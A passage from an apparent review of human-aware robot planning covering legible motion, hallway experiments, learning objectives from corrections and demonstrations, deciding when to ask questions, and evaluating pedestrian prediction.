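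The condition must hold from every situation the robot could be in, so the robot can't start with an acceptable plan and then make a bad choice halfway through. The planner starts with the robot's own best plan and changes one action at a time, losing some return with each change. It abandons a line of search once a plan breaks the limit.

The protection depends heavily on δ. If δ is 0.5, a plan with a full cup needs a return of only 9, and the robot would put the box next to the water. A single return also combines danger with ordinary performance, so a plan's speed could offset extra risk. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, set separate limits on safety and task performance, and apply the approach to robots that learn by trial and error. With both methods, the robot can still surprise the person. A robot that could speak might do better to tell them that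 the cup is full.

### Turning early to show the passing side

People walking towards a robot don't usually need to know its destination, but they do need to know which side it will pass on. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* makes this clear by rewarding the robot for turning early. Its planner multiplies the cost of each future moment by a markup factor that grows with time:

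total cost = the sum of μ<sup>t</sup> × (cost at step t), with μ greater than 1

In the simulations, μ was 1.05 and each step lasted a tenth of a second. The penalty for a turn was therefore 1.6 times as large if the robot delayed it by a second, and 3.4 times as large at the end of the 2.5-second plan. The planner has no explicit model of what an observer will infer and relies instead on the direction of travel being a strong signal. This makes the approach simpler to add to an existing planner than Dragan and Srinivasa's formula.

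Turning early can also shorten the robot's path if it has to move aside anyway. Suppose it needs to be half a metre to one side when it meets someone. Starting to move aside 2.5 m before that point makes its path there 5 cm longer than a straight one, while waiting until the last metre makes it 12 cm longer.

The planner also has an inconvenience budget, which limits how much the robot gives up for other people:

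(inconvenience of the planned path − inconvenience of the ideal path) ÷ (inconvenience of the ideal path) ≤ 0.2

The ideal path is the one the robot would take if nobody were there, and inconvenience combines the length of the path, changes in speed and the distance left to the goal. Unlike a courtesy term, the budget limits the robot's own inconvenience, partly to keep the robot from freezing. To predict the person's response, the planner computes the best path for the robot and the person in turn, and repeats this three times.

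In simulated head-on meetings, the robot turned early, the simulated person turned the other way, and the two stayed at least 1 m apart. A purely reactive robot stopped almost at once, and the person did most of the avoiding. When the researchers removed the markup and the budget but kept the predictions of the person's response, the simulated person swayed from side to side before passing.

Within any one plan, however, the robot must stay within the budget, while it is only penalized for getting too close to the person. This priority is questionable if the person keeps walking straight ahead. The researchers suggest that a separate safety filter could be added, and those who believe safety must not depend on cooperation would insist on one.

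They also ran human-in-the-loop tests, in which a person steered the simulated pedestrian from a first-person view. The planner produced ten plans a second on a laptop, which showed that the method is fast enough to use with people. However, the researchers reported no measurements of how well people read the robot's movements, and they left real-world trials to future work.

### The hallway experiment

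Goyal and colleagues measured people's responses in a laboratory hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long. The 45 participants were mostly in their early twenties and fairly familiar with robots. They walked back and forth to put stickers on an easel at each end while a wheeled robot travelled the other way, so the two met head-on every time. Each person made six crossings with each of five versions of the robot's planner.

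One version had no legibility term. Another rewarded the robot for making its destination clear, as in the cup example. In a hallway, the most efficient path to one end can't be mistaken for a path to the other, so this robot just drove towards its destination. The remaining three signalled which side they would pass on. The "fixed side" robot signalled a side that the researchers had picked at random, and the "adaptive side" robot chose the side the person seemed less likely to take. The "social momentum" robot tracked the direction in which it and the person were beginning to turn around each other, and reinforced it.

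| Version | Conflict settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| No legibility term | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

The researchers counted a conflict as settled once the robot and the person were on course to pass with at least 0.8 m between their centres, and stayed on such a course. Conflicts were settled about a second earlier with all three side-signalling versions than with the others, and people changed speed less abruptly. Signalling the destination was no better than having no legibility term, and participants complained that the robot ignored where they were.

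This is good evidence that a robot's signals matter, but weaker evidence that people understood them. A robot that moves aside early increases the predicted gap even if the person hasn't noticed. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot was headed, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. The researchers also chose the conflict and avoidance measures after the experiment, as an exploratory analysis.

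Letting people have the side they wanted may also explain part of the result. The two adaptive versions tended to do this, and people rated only these two as more competent than the robot with no legibility term. The fixed-side robot gave a clear signal but didn't adapt to people's choice of side. People walked more smoothly with it but didn't rate it higher, and some participants found it unresponsive.

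Even with the best version, people did about three-quarters of the avoiding. The robot's top speed was 0.33 m/s, less than a third of their average walking speed, which probably limited how much it could contribute.

### People who are looking at their phones

A signal is useless to someone who doesn't take it in. The planner represents inattention with a number λ, which divides the costs in the observer's calculation:

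P(side | movement so far) ∝ e^(−cost ÷ λ)

Suppose the robot's movement makes the cost of passing on the left look 2 higher than the cost of passing on the right. With λ at 1, an observer would be 88% sure that the robot was going right. With λ at 4, they would be only 62% sure, and the cost difference would have to be 8 to bring them back to 88%. As λ increases further, the two sides come closer to seeming equally likely.

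To see whether distraction has this effect on real people, Goyal and colleagues recruited another 45 participants, who walked the same hallway while listening to a passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The task distracted them. They reported about twice the mental demand of the first group and walked more slowly, at 0.96 m/s compared with 1.11 m/s.

This time the researchers tested only social momentum, the adaptive side and the version with no legibility term. Conflicts were settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with social momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds with no legibility term. Social momentum therefore settled conflicts about 1.5 seconds earlier than the version with no legibility term, compared with 1.4 seconds earlier in the attentive group. People also accelerated less around the social momentum robot, particularly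 if they walked fast. That difference was not statistically significant for the adaptive-side robot.

Distracted participants rated all three versions about equally, so the benefit appeared only in how the participants moved. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what the robot intends. Another possibility is that the robot got out of the way sooner, which would help even someone who hadn't seen it.

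The researchers had predicted that legible movement would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this. They also found no sign that distraction reduced the benefit, though they compared two different groups and could have missed a modest change. The conditions were mild because the robot moved slowly and participants knew it would come towards them on every crossing, unlike someone who steps out of a lift while reading a message.

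### Limits of a clear signal

Exaggerating a robot's motion stops making it more legible after a point. In Dragan and Srinivasa's two-goal example, a planner that maximised only legibility would keep bending the path further from the other object, so they capped the path's cost at β. They varied this cap in an online experiment in which 320 participants watched a moving dot. Legibility improved as β rose to 40 and then levelled off.

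In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the path. They were less confident in the right answer when the limit β was 320 than when it was 40, and more inclined to think that the dot was going to neither object. The best limit depends on the situation and the observer, so a robot can't use 40 everywhere.

Legibility can also conflict with safety. When Dragan and Srinivasa placed an obstacle near the direct path, the planner moved the robot closer to the obstacle to make the robot's goal clearer. A robot that has to keep a strict distance from people may have little room for signalling. Crowding restricts signalling too. If three cups stand in a row, a curved path to the middle one would suggest that the robot is reaching for one of its neighbours, so the direct path is the clearest.

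Moving in a way people can read is harder with several observers, because the same movement can mean different things to them. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves to its right to show an oncoming visitor which side to take. A porter about to overtake on that side would think the robot was cutting in. A planner could weight how each person would interpret the movement, but it may find no path that both would understand. The hallway experiment had one person at a time, and Goyal and colleagues are now moving their system into a university building to test it in crowds.

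People can also read a robot's movement correctly and still object to its plan. If the hospital robot signals early that it will drive past the door the nurse is heading for, she can wait and avoid a collision, but she still loses time. Clear movement doesn't fix an objective that ignores her destination, or one that a user has set badly.

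## The view that robots should learn or ask what people want

If a robot's objective leaves out something people care about, predicting their actions better and moving more clearly only help it pursue the wrong aim more smoothly. On this view, the robot has to find out what people want by watching them, learning from their corrections or asking.

### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Planning normally starts with an objective and looks for the behaviour that best achieves it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the objective that best explains it. Researchers usually write that objective as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a task:

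reward for a path = θ<sub>1</sub> × Φ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> × Φ<sub>2</sub> + …

Each Φ is the total of one feature along the path, such as its length or its distance from a laptop. Each θ is a weight for how much the person cares about that feature. Designers choose the features, and the robot estimates the weights.

Suppose a robot watches someone carry coffee across a room. The direct route is 2 m long and passes 0.2 m from a laptop, while a detour is 2.5 m long and passes 0.6 m from it. If the reward is w times the clearance minus the length, the routes are equally good at w = 1.25, so someone who takes the detour probably has a higher w.

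The robot can allow for people's mistakes by using the noisily rational choice model. With β at 1, a person with a w of 3 would take the detour 67% of the time, and a person who didn't care about the laptop would take it 38% of the time. If the robot initially considers the two equally likely, seeing one detour raises the probability it assigns to w = 3 to 64%, and seeing three raises it to 85%.

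A robot can collect this kind of evidence without interrupting anyone, but it mostly learns what people want for themselves. For example, it can infer from a nurse's route that she wants to reach a door, but not how much room she wants it to give her.

### Learning from a push

Someone working beside a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. Most control software treats the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about the objective the robot should have had.

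To use this evidence, the robot needs to know what path the person would have preferred. A push lasts only a moment, so the robot spreads its effect into a smooth bend in the planned path, as *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. It then adds up each feature along the original and corrected paths and updates each weight:

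new weight = old weight + α × (total on the corrected path − total on the original path)

α controls how quickly the robot learns. Suppose a robot arm carrying a mug uses two features similar to those in *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023), closeness to the tabletop and distance from a laptop. Someone pushes the arm down, which also brings it nearer the laptop. With α at 0.1, the weights change as follows.

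| | Closeness to the table | Distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the original path | 4 | 8 |
| Total on the corrected path | 7 | 6 |
| Old weight | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| New weight | 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 | 1.0 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 |

With the old weights, the original path scores 10 and the corrected path scores 9.5. With the new weights, they score 9.6 and 10.4, so the robot stays low after the person lets go. It would also stay low over a second table, because it has changed its objective rather than just one path.

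However, the robot now gives the laptop less weight, which the person may not have intended. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To avoid it, they update only the weight of the feature most closely related to the correction, which here would be closeness to the table. The laptop's weight would stay at 1.0, and the robot would still prefer the lower path, by 11.6 to 11.2.

In simulations, their method did better than an arm that only gave way and one that bent its path without changing its objective. It did almost as well as a much slower calculation of the best possible response. They also tested the method on a real arm that started with the wrong objective. Participants could teach the arm the task by pushing it, and they preferred it to a robot that didn't learn.

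### When the robot has no feature for what matters

The update can change only the weights of features the robot already has. Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab describes people correcting a robot to get it to carry coffee mugs closer to the table. The robot instead learned to carry the mugs at an angle and spilled the coffee.

This can happen because pushing down on an arm may also rotate its hand. Suppose a push lowers a mug by 20 cm and tips it by 15 degrees. If the robot has a feature for tilt but none for height, it can detect only the change in tilt, so it infers that the person wants tilted mugs. Every further push down strengthens this mistake.

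*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a case that matters more for safety, in which a person pushes a robot away because it is too close, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The paper proposes that a robot learn less from corrections its model can't explain. For example, a person who wanted the robot to tilt a mug would probably twist its hand, which is easier than pushing it down, so a downward push suggests that the person may want something outside the robot's model.

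*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea further with a robot that estimates β, its confidence in its model, together with the weights. Suppose that, if its model is reliable, the robot expects a downward push 10% of the time from someone who wants a tilted mug and 1% of the time from someone who wants a level one. If its model is unreliable, it expects the push 33% of the time from either person.

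After one push, a robot that always trusted its model would go from 50% to 91% sure that the person wanted a tilted mug. A robot that began with equal belief in all four combinations of mug preference and model reliability would be only 56% sure that the person wanted a tilted mug and 86% sure that its model was unreliable, so it would barely change its objective.

This prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the mug would still be too high, and the person would have to keep pushing or find someone to add the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues also point out that a robot can sometimes explain a correction fairly well with the wrong feature and mistake the remaining difference for the person's clumsiness. Giving the robot more features makes this more likely, because it then has more ways to explain any single correction. It would need many varied corrections to discover that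 no combination of its features fits them all.

### Features that people forget to demonstrate

Sometimes the robot's objective includes the right feature, but people's demonstrations don't show how much it matters. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care how close the arm gets to the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

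*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for features varying unusually widely between demonstrations. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, asks for more demonstrations, and gives extra weight to what they show about that feature.

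Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The robot named the feature in one condition, showed its current best path in another, and asked for more demonstrations in the third. The researchers measured the change in how well the learned objective matched the true one, on a scale where 1 was the difference between the worst and best available paths. The match improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and worsened by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions.

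These differences are small, and much of the benefit seems to come from knowing how to weight the new demonstrations. When the researchers gave the named feature extra weight in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 participants liked this version best. Another five preferred to see the robot's path because it gave them something concrete to fix. The robot named the right feature every time in this study, which it would not always do in practice.

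### People who are mistaken about the robot

A person can also give the robot the wrong objective because they misunderstand what it will do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, call this expectation mismatch. In their basic example, a robot can press one of two switches and can't act again afterwards. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. A supervisor wants the safe state but confuses the two switches, so the reward they choose makes the robot press the one that leads to the unsafe state.

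Changing the reward doesn't help while the supervisor still has this belief. They would accept only a reward that favours the wrong switch, because one that favoured the right switch would look like a mistake to them. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that there may be no single "true" reward that works in both the person's model of the task and the robot's. This is a serious objection to methods that try to find one.

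The proof depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could instead reward it for reaching the safe state, the robot could use its own, correct knowledge of the switches to get there. Mechergui and Sreedharan similarly propose that the robot work out which states the person expected it to reach or avoid, because those expectations still apply when the person is wrong about how the robot works.

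*Goal Alignment* (2024) gives a household example. Someone asks a robot for tea without mentioning that they want good leaves. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard, so the robot would use those. The person also suggests a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch the good leaves, but the robot can't climb ladders.

The robot can still learn from this plan by working out what the result would be if the plan succeeded. The tea would contain good leaves, and the ladder would be beside the cupboard. The robot then asks which of these facts matter and looks for its own way to make them true. Unlike in explicable planning, the robot tries to match the outcome the person expected rather than the steps they expected it to take.

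### Changing the surroundings

In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) propose measuring expectation mismatch by goal state divergence, the set of facts that are true in either the final state a person expects or the one the robot produces, but not in both.

In their example, someone asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose, the water shatters the lamps, and the sparks start a fire. Suppose the expected final state is "plants watered, pail empty", and the actual one is "plants watered, lamps broken, greenhouse on fire". The divergence then contains three facts: the empty pail, the broken lamps and the fire.

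Designers rarely know which plan a person has in mind, so the software calculates the smallest and largest possible divergence across all the plans that the person and the robot could choose. If the largest divergence is zero, the final state can't surprise the person. The software then searches for the cheapest set of changes to the surroundings that keeps both divergences within chosen limits.

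In the greenhouse, this could mean removing the hose or covering the lamps. Moving the hose further away would make the robot less likely to use it, but the largest possible divergence would stay the same because the robot could still fetch it.

The same approach could help in the Danish hospital basement, where staff expected robots to keep to their marked lanes. The robots would need to leave the lanes less often if trucks and stray objects were kept out of them.

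Sikes and colleagues tested their method on standard planning problems. It took about 4 to 118 seconds per problem, compared with 18 to 454 seconds for a method that tried possible changes one by one. These tests show that the calculation is practical for small problems, but not that it makes real people less likely to be surprised. The measure also gives every fact the same weight, whether the fact is about a fire or an empty pail.

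### Asking when the answer would change the plan

Often the simplest way to find out what someone wants is to ask. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for deciding when a robot should ask. A prediction model assigns a confidence to each possible intent, and the robot keeps every intent above a threshold and finds the best action for each. If the best action is the same for all of them, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks the person which intent is right.

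Suppose the hospital robot estimates a 50% chance that the nurse will walk straight on, 40% that she will turn into the door and 10% that she will turn back. With a threshold of 20%, it considers only the first two possibilities. If waiting short of the door is best in both cases, it waits without asking, but if it should drive on in one case and wait in the other, it asks.

Prediction models are often overconfident, so Lidard and colleagues used 400 sample scenarios to choose the threshold. They also adjusted how evenly the model spreads its confidence over the possible intents. They kept only settings that, with 99% confidence, would limit how often the robot leaves out the right action in similar scenarios. Designers can also limit how often the robot asks, but if the two limits are too strict, no setting will satisfy both.

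The table shows results from three of their tests. KnowNo is an earlier method that adjusts only the threshold and doesn't limit the number of questions.

| Task | Error limit | Errors without help | Errors with the new method | Runs with a question, new method | Runs with a question, KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways (simulated) | 15% | 41% | 14% | 27% | 58% |
| Sorting objects | 25% | 42% | 24% | 87% | 98% |
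| Sorting with two arms | 25% | 60% | 25% | 85% | 93% |

In the hallway task, two vehicles had to swap ends of a room connected by five passages, each wide enough for only one vehicle. The robot vehicle didn't know which passage the simulated driver would choose. Asking in about a quarter of the runs reduced its errors by two-thirds, which is worthwhile if the questions are not much of a burden. In the sorting tasks, however, the robot asked for help in most runs and still made errors in about a quarter of them.

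Better predictions reduced the need for questions. In the hallway task, the robot with a better prediction model asked questions in only 4% of runs and made errors in 13%. With the best model, it needed no questions and made no errors.

The researchers report that, in a simulated house, the robot made errors in 14% of runs with the new method, compared with 39% for a version that could never ask questions. This gap is hard to explain because the robot using the new method asked no questions either, so it should have had little advantage.

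The guarantee also covers only the choice of action. In the two-arm task, the robot chose the right plan 75% of the time but carried it out in only 67% of 30 trials. The method assumes that people can put their intent into words. Lidard and colleagues leave settings with several people, or with uncooperative ones, to future work.

### Fewer questions, and none at all

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, penalize a search-and-rescue drone for each question so that it asks only about things that could affect its route. In their simulations, the penalty is 10 for each round of questions, plus 1 for each object the person has to check.

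Suppose the drone can take the shortest route only if it can get past both a fire and a net. It estimates a 5% chance of getting past the fire and a 90% chance of getting past the net. Asking about both together carries a penalty of 12, while asking about one carries a penalty of 11. If the drone asks about the fire first, there is a 5% chance it will also need to ask about the net, so the average penalty is 11.55. If it asks about the net first, the average is 20.9. The drone should therefore ask about the fire first, because the answer will probably rule out the route.

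In tests with a real drone and three spoken commands, a drone using this method asked an average of 1.3 questions, while one that asked about every uncertainty averaged 2.7. Both completed all three tasks. A drone that asked nothing completed only one, because two of the commands didn't specify which box held the medicine. Three commands are too few to measure success rates precisely, but the comparison shows that about half of the second drone's questions were unnecessary.

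Fang and colleagues also tested a drone that asked nothing and inferred a person's next task from their movement. It scored each task as

e<sup>−0.3 × distance in metres + alignment</sup>

where alignment is 1 for someone heading straight towards the task and −1 for someone heading directly away. For example, if a person is walking towards a task 4 m away and directly away from another 2 m away, the scores are 0.82 and 0.20. Considering only this movement, the drone would be 80% sure that they were going to the further task.

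If that task needed two agents, the drone went to help. If it needed only one, the drone looked for another task. On average, the drone and a person steering a ground vehicle finished in 20.6 seconds, compared with 27.6 seconds when the drone always went to the nearest unfinished task. However, the person had few possible tasks, and the drone had all their locations.

### People who change their minds

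A robot that has correctly inferred a person's goal can soon be wrong if the person changes their mind. The "critical decision points" method, which steers people into revealing their goals, assumes that those goals stay the same. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) removed that assumption for a robot that helps a person cook.

The robot compares the person's actions with known ways to make 30 recipes. If no recipe fits any of the sets of past actions it is tracking, it concludes that the person has switched recipes. To decide which earlier steps are still useful, it ranks them by how many recipes they appear in, then drops those that appear in the fewest until the rest fit a recipe together with the latest action. For example, it would drop switching on the blender, which is useful only for a smoothie, before it dropped fetching berries, which is useful for both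 a smoothie and a parfait.

The robot then uses the same kind of steering to find out the new goal.

Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 possible switches from one recipe to another. With their method, the robot identified the new goal sooner and wasted fewer steps than with three earlier methods, even when the simulated person made a mistake 10% of the time. In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a smoothie to a parfait by putting yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The robot soon detected the change and fetched oatmeal.

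The method needs a list of possible goals, and it assumes that the robot and the person take turns and never repeat an action. The robot took 2 to 5 seconds to choose each step, which is fast enough for cooking but can be too slow in a corridor, where two people can meet and pass in less time.

### The cost of teaching a robot

Learning from people takes their time and effort, and guiding an arm through a whole movement is tiring. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025) describes a robot designed to need only a brief touch. It uses sensors in its joints to estimate where someone touched it and how hard, then changes its path accordingly. This makes corrections easier, but the person still has to touch a moving robot, possibly to keep it from hitting them.

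Questions also interrupt people. The nurse and the hospital robot will meet in 4 seconds, barely enough time for the robot to ask where she is going and hear the answer. If it stops to ask, it delays its delivery and perhaps the nurse. A robot that asked for help in a quarter of its encounters would add to the interruptions hospital staff already deal with.

Relying on people to teach a robot is easiest to justify when they also benefit from what it learns. Someone who uses a robot arm every day may be happy to correct it a few times in the first week. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot once gains almost nothing from teaching it and has not agreed to. They may not know that it learns from being pushed, and may not want to touch it at all.

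A robot that learns mainly from its users may adopt their priorities at other people's expense. The kitchen staff in the Danish hospital disliked the robots' frequent stops. If the robots learned from the staff, they might stop less often and get in the porters' way even more. A porter's shove would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the robot should keep closer to the wall or that it shouldn't be there. Designers would still have to decide whose corrections the robot should learn from.

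## Whether better prediction helps and whether people cooperate

A robot that has learned what a person wants still has to forecast where they will walk and whether they will make room for it. The five views depend on different answers to these questions. On the view that safety must not depend on cooperation, a better forecast mainly saves time by letting the robot keep a smaller margin around people. Planning on people making room works only if they do so for robots, and about as much as the planner predicts. A planner that relies on the robot's effect on people has to predict how they will respond to each movement the robot might make. Legible movement can work with a cruder forecast, as long as people act on what they see. The case for learning people's aims or asking about them assumes that knowing those aims will help a robot move around people.

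### Building towers around a robot

Stratton and colleagues tested prediction and cooperation with 80 people, half at the University of Michigan and half at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. Two people at a time worked in a square 3.5 m across, with six small tables around its edge. Each person built towers from blocks of two colours, piled on opposite sides of the square, so the two often crossed paths. The robot drove from table to table. The researchers told participants that it was monitoring their progress, and asked them to walk at a natural pace and not to talk.

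Each pair did five rounds of about three and a half minutes, with the same planner but a different method of predicting people's movements in each round. The Michigan robot was a slim Stretch weighing 24.5 kg. The Toulouse robot was a PR2, which weighs 227 kg and takes up four times as much floor space. Both had a top speed of 0.3 m/s.

The researchers scored the predictions by average displacement error, the usual measure in this field. It is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions:

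average displacement error = (|s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>1</sub>\*| + |s<sub>2</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>\*| + … + |s<sub>T</sub> − s<sub>T</sub>\*|) ÷ T

Here s<sub>1</sub> is the predicted position at the first step, s<sub>1</sub>\* is the actual position, and T is the number of steps. The experiment used 12 steps, 0.4 seconds apart. For example, errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 m over three steps give an average displacement error of 0.5 m.

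| Prediction model | What it assumes | Error, Michigan | Error, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | The planner ignores people | – | – |
| Static | People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | People keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | People move like the pedestrians in its training data, and react to one another and the robot | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
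| CoHAN | People and the robot share the work of avoiding each other equally | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

The last two models, the Human Scene Transformer and CoHAN, allow for cooperation. The Human Scene Transformer is a neural network, while CoHAN calculates paths for the people and the robot together. In Michigan, CoHAN was less accurate than assuming that people would stand still, but in Toulouse it was almost as accurate as the best model.

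### Lower errors without better teamwork

When the robot predicted people more accurately, productivity was lower at both sites, for people and for the team on average, so lower prediction error was not enough to improve teamwork. People moved more smoothly when errors were lower, but their ratings of workload and discomfort were not significantly related to the error.

Productivity may have affected the forecast error, as well as the other way round. Someone who hurries between tables finishes sooner but also covers more ground in 4.8 seconds, which can make a wrong forecast worse. The result therefore doesn't mean that accurate forecasts slow people down. Even the lowest error, 0.93 m, was more than a quarter of the square's width, so the experiment can't show what a highly accurate forecast would achieve.

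Teams were more productive with the robot that ignored people than with the robot that used either cooperation model (p < 0.001). This is partly because the team's score includes the robot's own productivity, and this robot reached its goals fastest. People accelerated and braked least around it, and some found it more predictable. However, people reported more discomfort with it than with the robot that used the Human Scene Transformer.

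People took less direct paths around CoHAN than around any of the other versions, and felt more discomfort with it than with the static or constant-velocity models. But teams were more productive with CoHAN than with the static model. The Human Scene Transformer received the most positive comments, and one participant compared it to a robot that a person was steering remotely.

These results are evidence against the claim that adding cooperation to a forecast will improve navigation. They are weaker evidence against joint planning, as used in interacting Gaussian processes and SICNav, because the planner here compared all its candidate movements against a single forecast. CoHAN also ran without its usual ability to back away, and it updated its plan only eight times a second, compared with 50 for the simpler models, although early trials suggested that eight was enough.

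### Forecasts that are equally wrong

Average displacement error measures how far a forecast is from the truth, but not in which direction. Suppose a person is walking at 1 m/s towards a point 3 m away that the robot also has to cross. One forecast puts their speed at 0.8 m/s and another at 1.2 m/s. Over 12 steps, both have an average displacement error of 0.52 m.

The person will reach the crossing point in 3 seconds. The slow forecast is 3.75 seconds, and the fast one is 2.5. If the robot needs 3.4 seconds to clear the point, it will go first and block the person's way with the slow forecast, but wait with the fast one. Replanning can correct the mistake, but a robot with a top speed of 0.3 m/s can't get out of the way quickly.

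Stratton and colleagues checked whether their own forecasts varied in this way. They grouped forecasts whose errors were within 5 cm of each other, then compared the predicted speeds and path directness with the real ones. Both differed widely within each group, even where the average displacement error was low. A model can therefore win a prediction contest and still make the mistakes that matter most to a robot. Researchers need a measure that gives more weight to errors that would change the robot's decision.

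### Who did the avoiding

To find out how much people cooperated, Stratton and colleagues used a responsibility measure from Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*. It starts by calculating how close a robot and a person would come if both kept their present speed and direction. The conflict between them is

conflict = max(0, 1 − closest predicted distance ÷ (robot's radius + person's radius))

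The distance is between their centres, so the conflict is 1 if they are heading straight for each other and 0 if they would just miss. Each one's contribution at a given moment is the difference between the actual conflict and what it would have been if that one had not changed speed or direction.

Suppose a robot and a person each have a radius of 0.3 m and are on course for a head-on collision. The person turns enough to increase the predicted distance from 0 to 0.3 m, which reduces the conflict from 1 to 0.5. The robot then turns and increases the distance to 0.6 m, which removes the rest of the conflict, so each has half of the responsibility. If the person now turned back and reduced the distance to 0.45 m, the conflict would rise to 0.25, and the person's contribution for that movement would be negative.

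*Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) extended the measure and tested it in a simulated crowd of 20 people. A robot that reacted only to people within 1 m had a median responsibility of 3%, against 33% for one that used the same avoidance rule as the simulated people. The measure can therefore distinguish a robot that plans ahead from one that leaves most of the avoiding to others.

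In the tower experiment, the average scores were as follows.

| Site | Robot's responsibility | People's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | 0.183 | 0.024 |

These averages don't show what percentage of the avoiding each side did, because a score can also be zero when nobody was on a collision course. The robot's score was significantly higher than people's at both sites, and the negative score in Michigan means that, on average, people's changes of direction made collisions slightly more likely. These results count against planners that assume an equal split and fit better with planners that allow for unequal shares. They probably also help explain why CoHAN's forecasts were so much worse in Michigan.

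The measure may make people look less cooperative than they were. Its baseline is walking on at a constant velocity, so a person who turns towards a table for a block gets a negative score if the turn brings them into the robot's path. Probst and colleagues say that the measure works best in open spaces, but the study took place in a small square lined with tables. The analysis left out the moments when the robot was turning towards its next table, but people's own turns between tables could still lower their scores.

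Reasonable behaviour can also produce a low score. Probst and colleagues give the example of a robot overtaking a slower pedestrian from behind. The pedestrian can't see the robot, so it is reasonable for the robot to do all the avoiding. The extended measure gives less weight to early avoidance than to late avoidance, so it could undervalue a robot that moves aside well in advance.

The averages combine rounds with different models. When the robot ignored people, they had to do any avoiding themselves, and the team still got a lot done. People may have stepped aside when the robot clearly wouldn't, and left the avoiding to the robot when it took them into account. Separate scores for each model would show whether this happened.

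### The exchange between robot and human efficiency

In the same experiment, people moved faster when the robot took longer paths (p < 0.01 at both sites). In Toulouse, they also took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and reported more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly.

These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, so something other than the robot's path could explain them, such as some rounds having more encounters than others. But busier rounds should have made everyone's paths less direct, whereas in Toulouse people's paths became more direct as the robot's became less direct. This suggests that the robot and the people were competing for the same space.

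People walked more smoothly when the robot used the Human Scene Transformer than when it used the constant-velocity model, with no clear loss of team productivity. The choice of prediction model therefore seems to affect how much people lose when the robot gains, although average displacement error is a poor guide for choosing one.

### Other tests of prediction

An earlier experiment, reported in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023), also found that better forecasts need not improve navigation. It used a self-balancing robot with a preferred speed of 0.8 m/s in a 3.6 m by 4.5 m space. It compared constant-velocity prediction with S-GAN, a neural network that can generate several possible futures for everyone present.

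In one condition, three people walked naturally between the corners. In another, one person walked straight ahead without trying to avoid the robot. In the last, one person set off across the space and then quickly turned back.

| People's behaviour | Error, constant velocity | Error, S-GAN with 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Walking naturally | 0.39 m | 0.26 m |
| Not avoiding the robot | 0.33 m | 0.28 m |
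| Turning back | 0.46 m | 0.35 m |

The neural network was more accurate every time, but the differences in the robot's closest distance to people and its time to the goal were not statistically significant. In simulation, the constant-velocity model was more accurate, but it didn't improve navigation either.

Each combination of model and behaviour had only 10 or 20 trials, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Poddar and colleagues did see a loose pattern of safer and faster trials when errors were lower. Participants also said informally that the robot felt safer and more comfortable with S-GAN, which measures of distance and time would not capture.

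The network's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. In their simulations, the researchers scored only the most accurate of the 20 forecasts, but a robot can't know in advance which one that will be. With a single forecast, S-GAN was less accurate than the constant-velocity model in the last two laboratory conditions.

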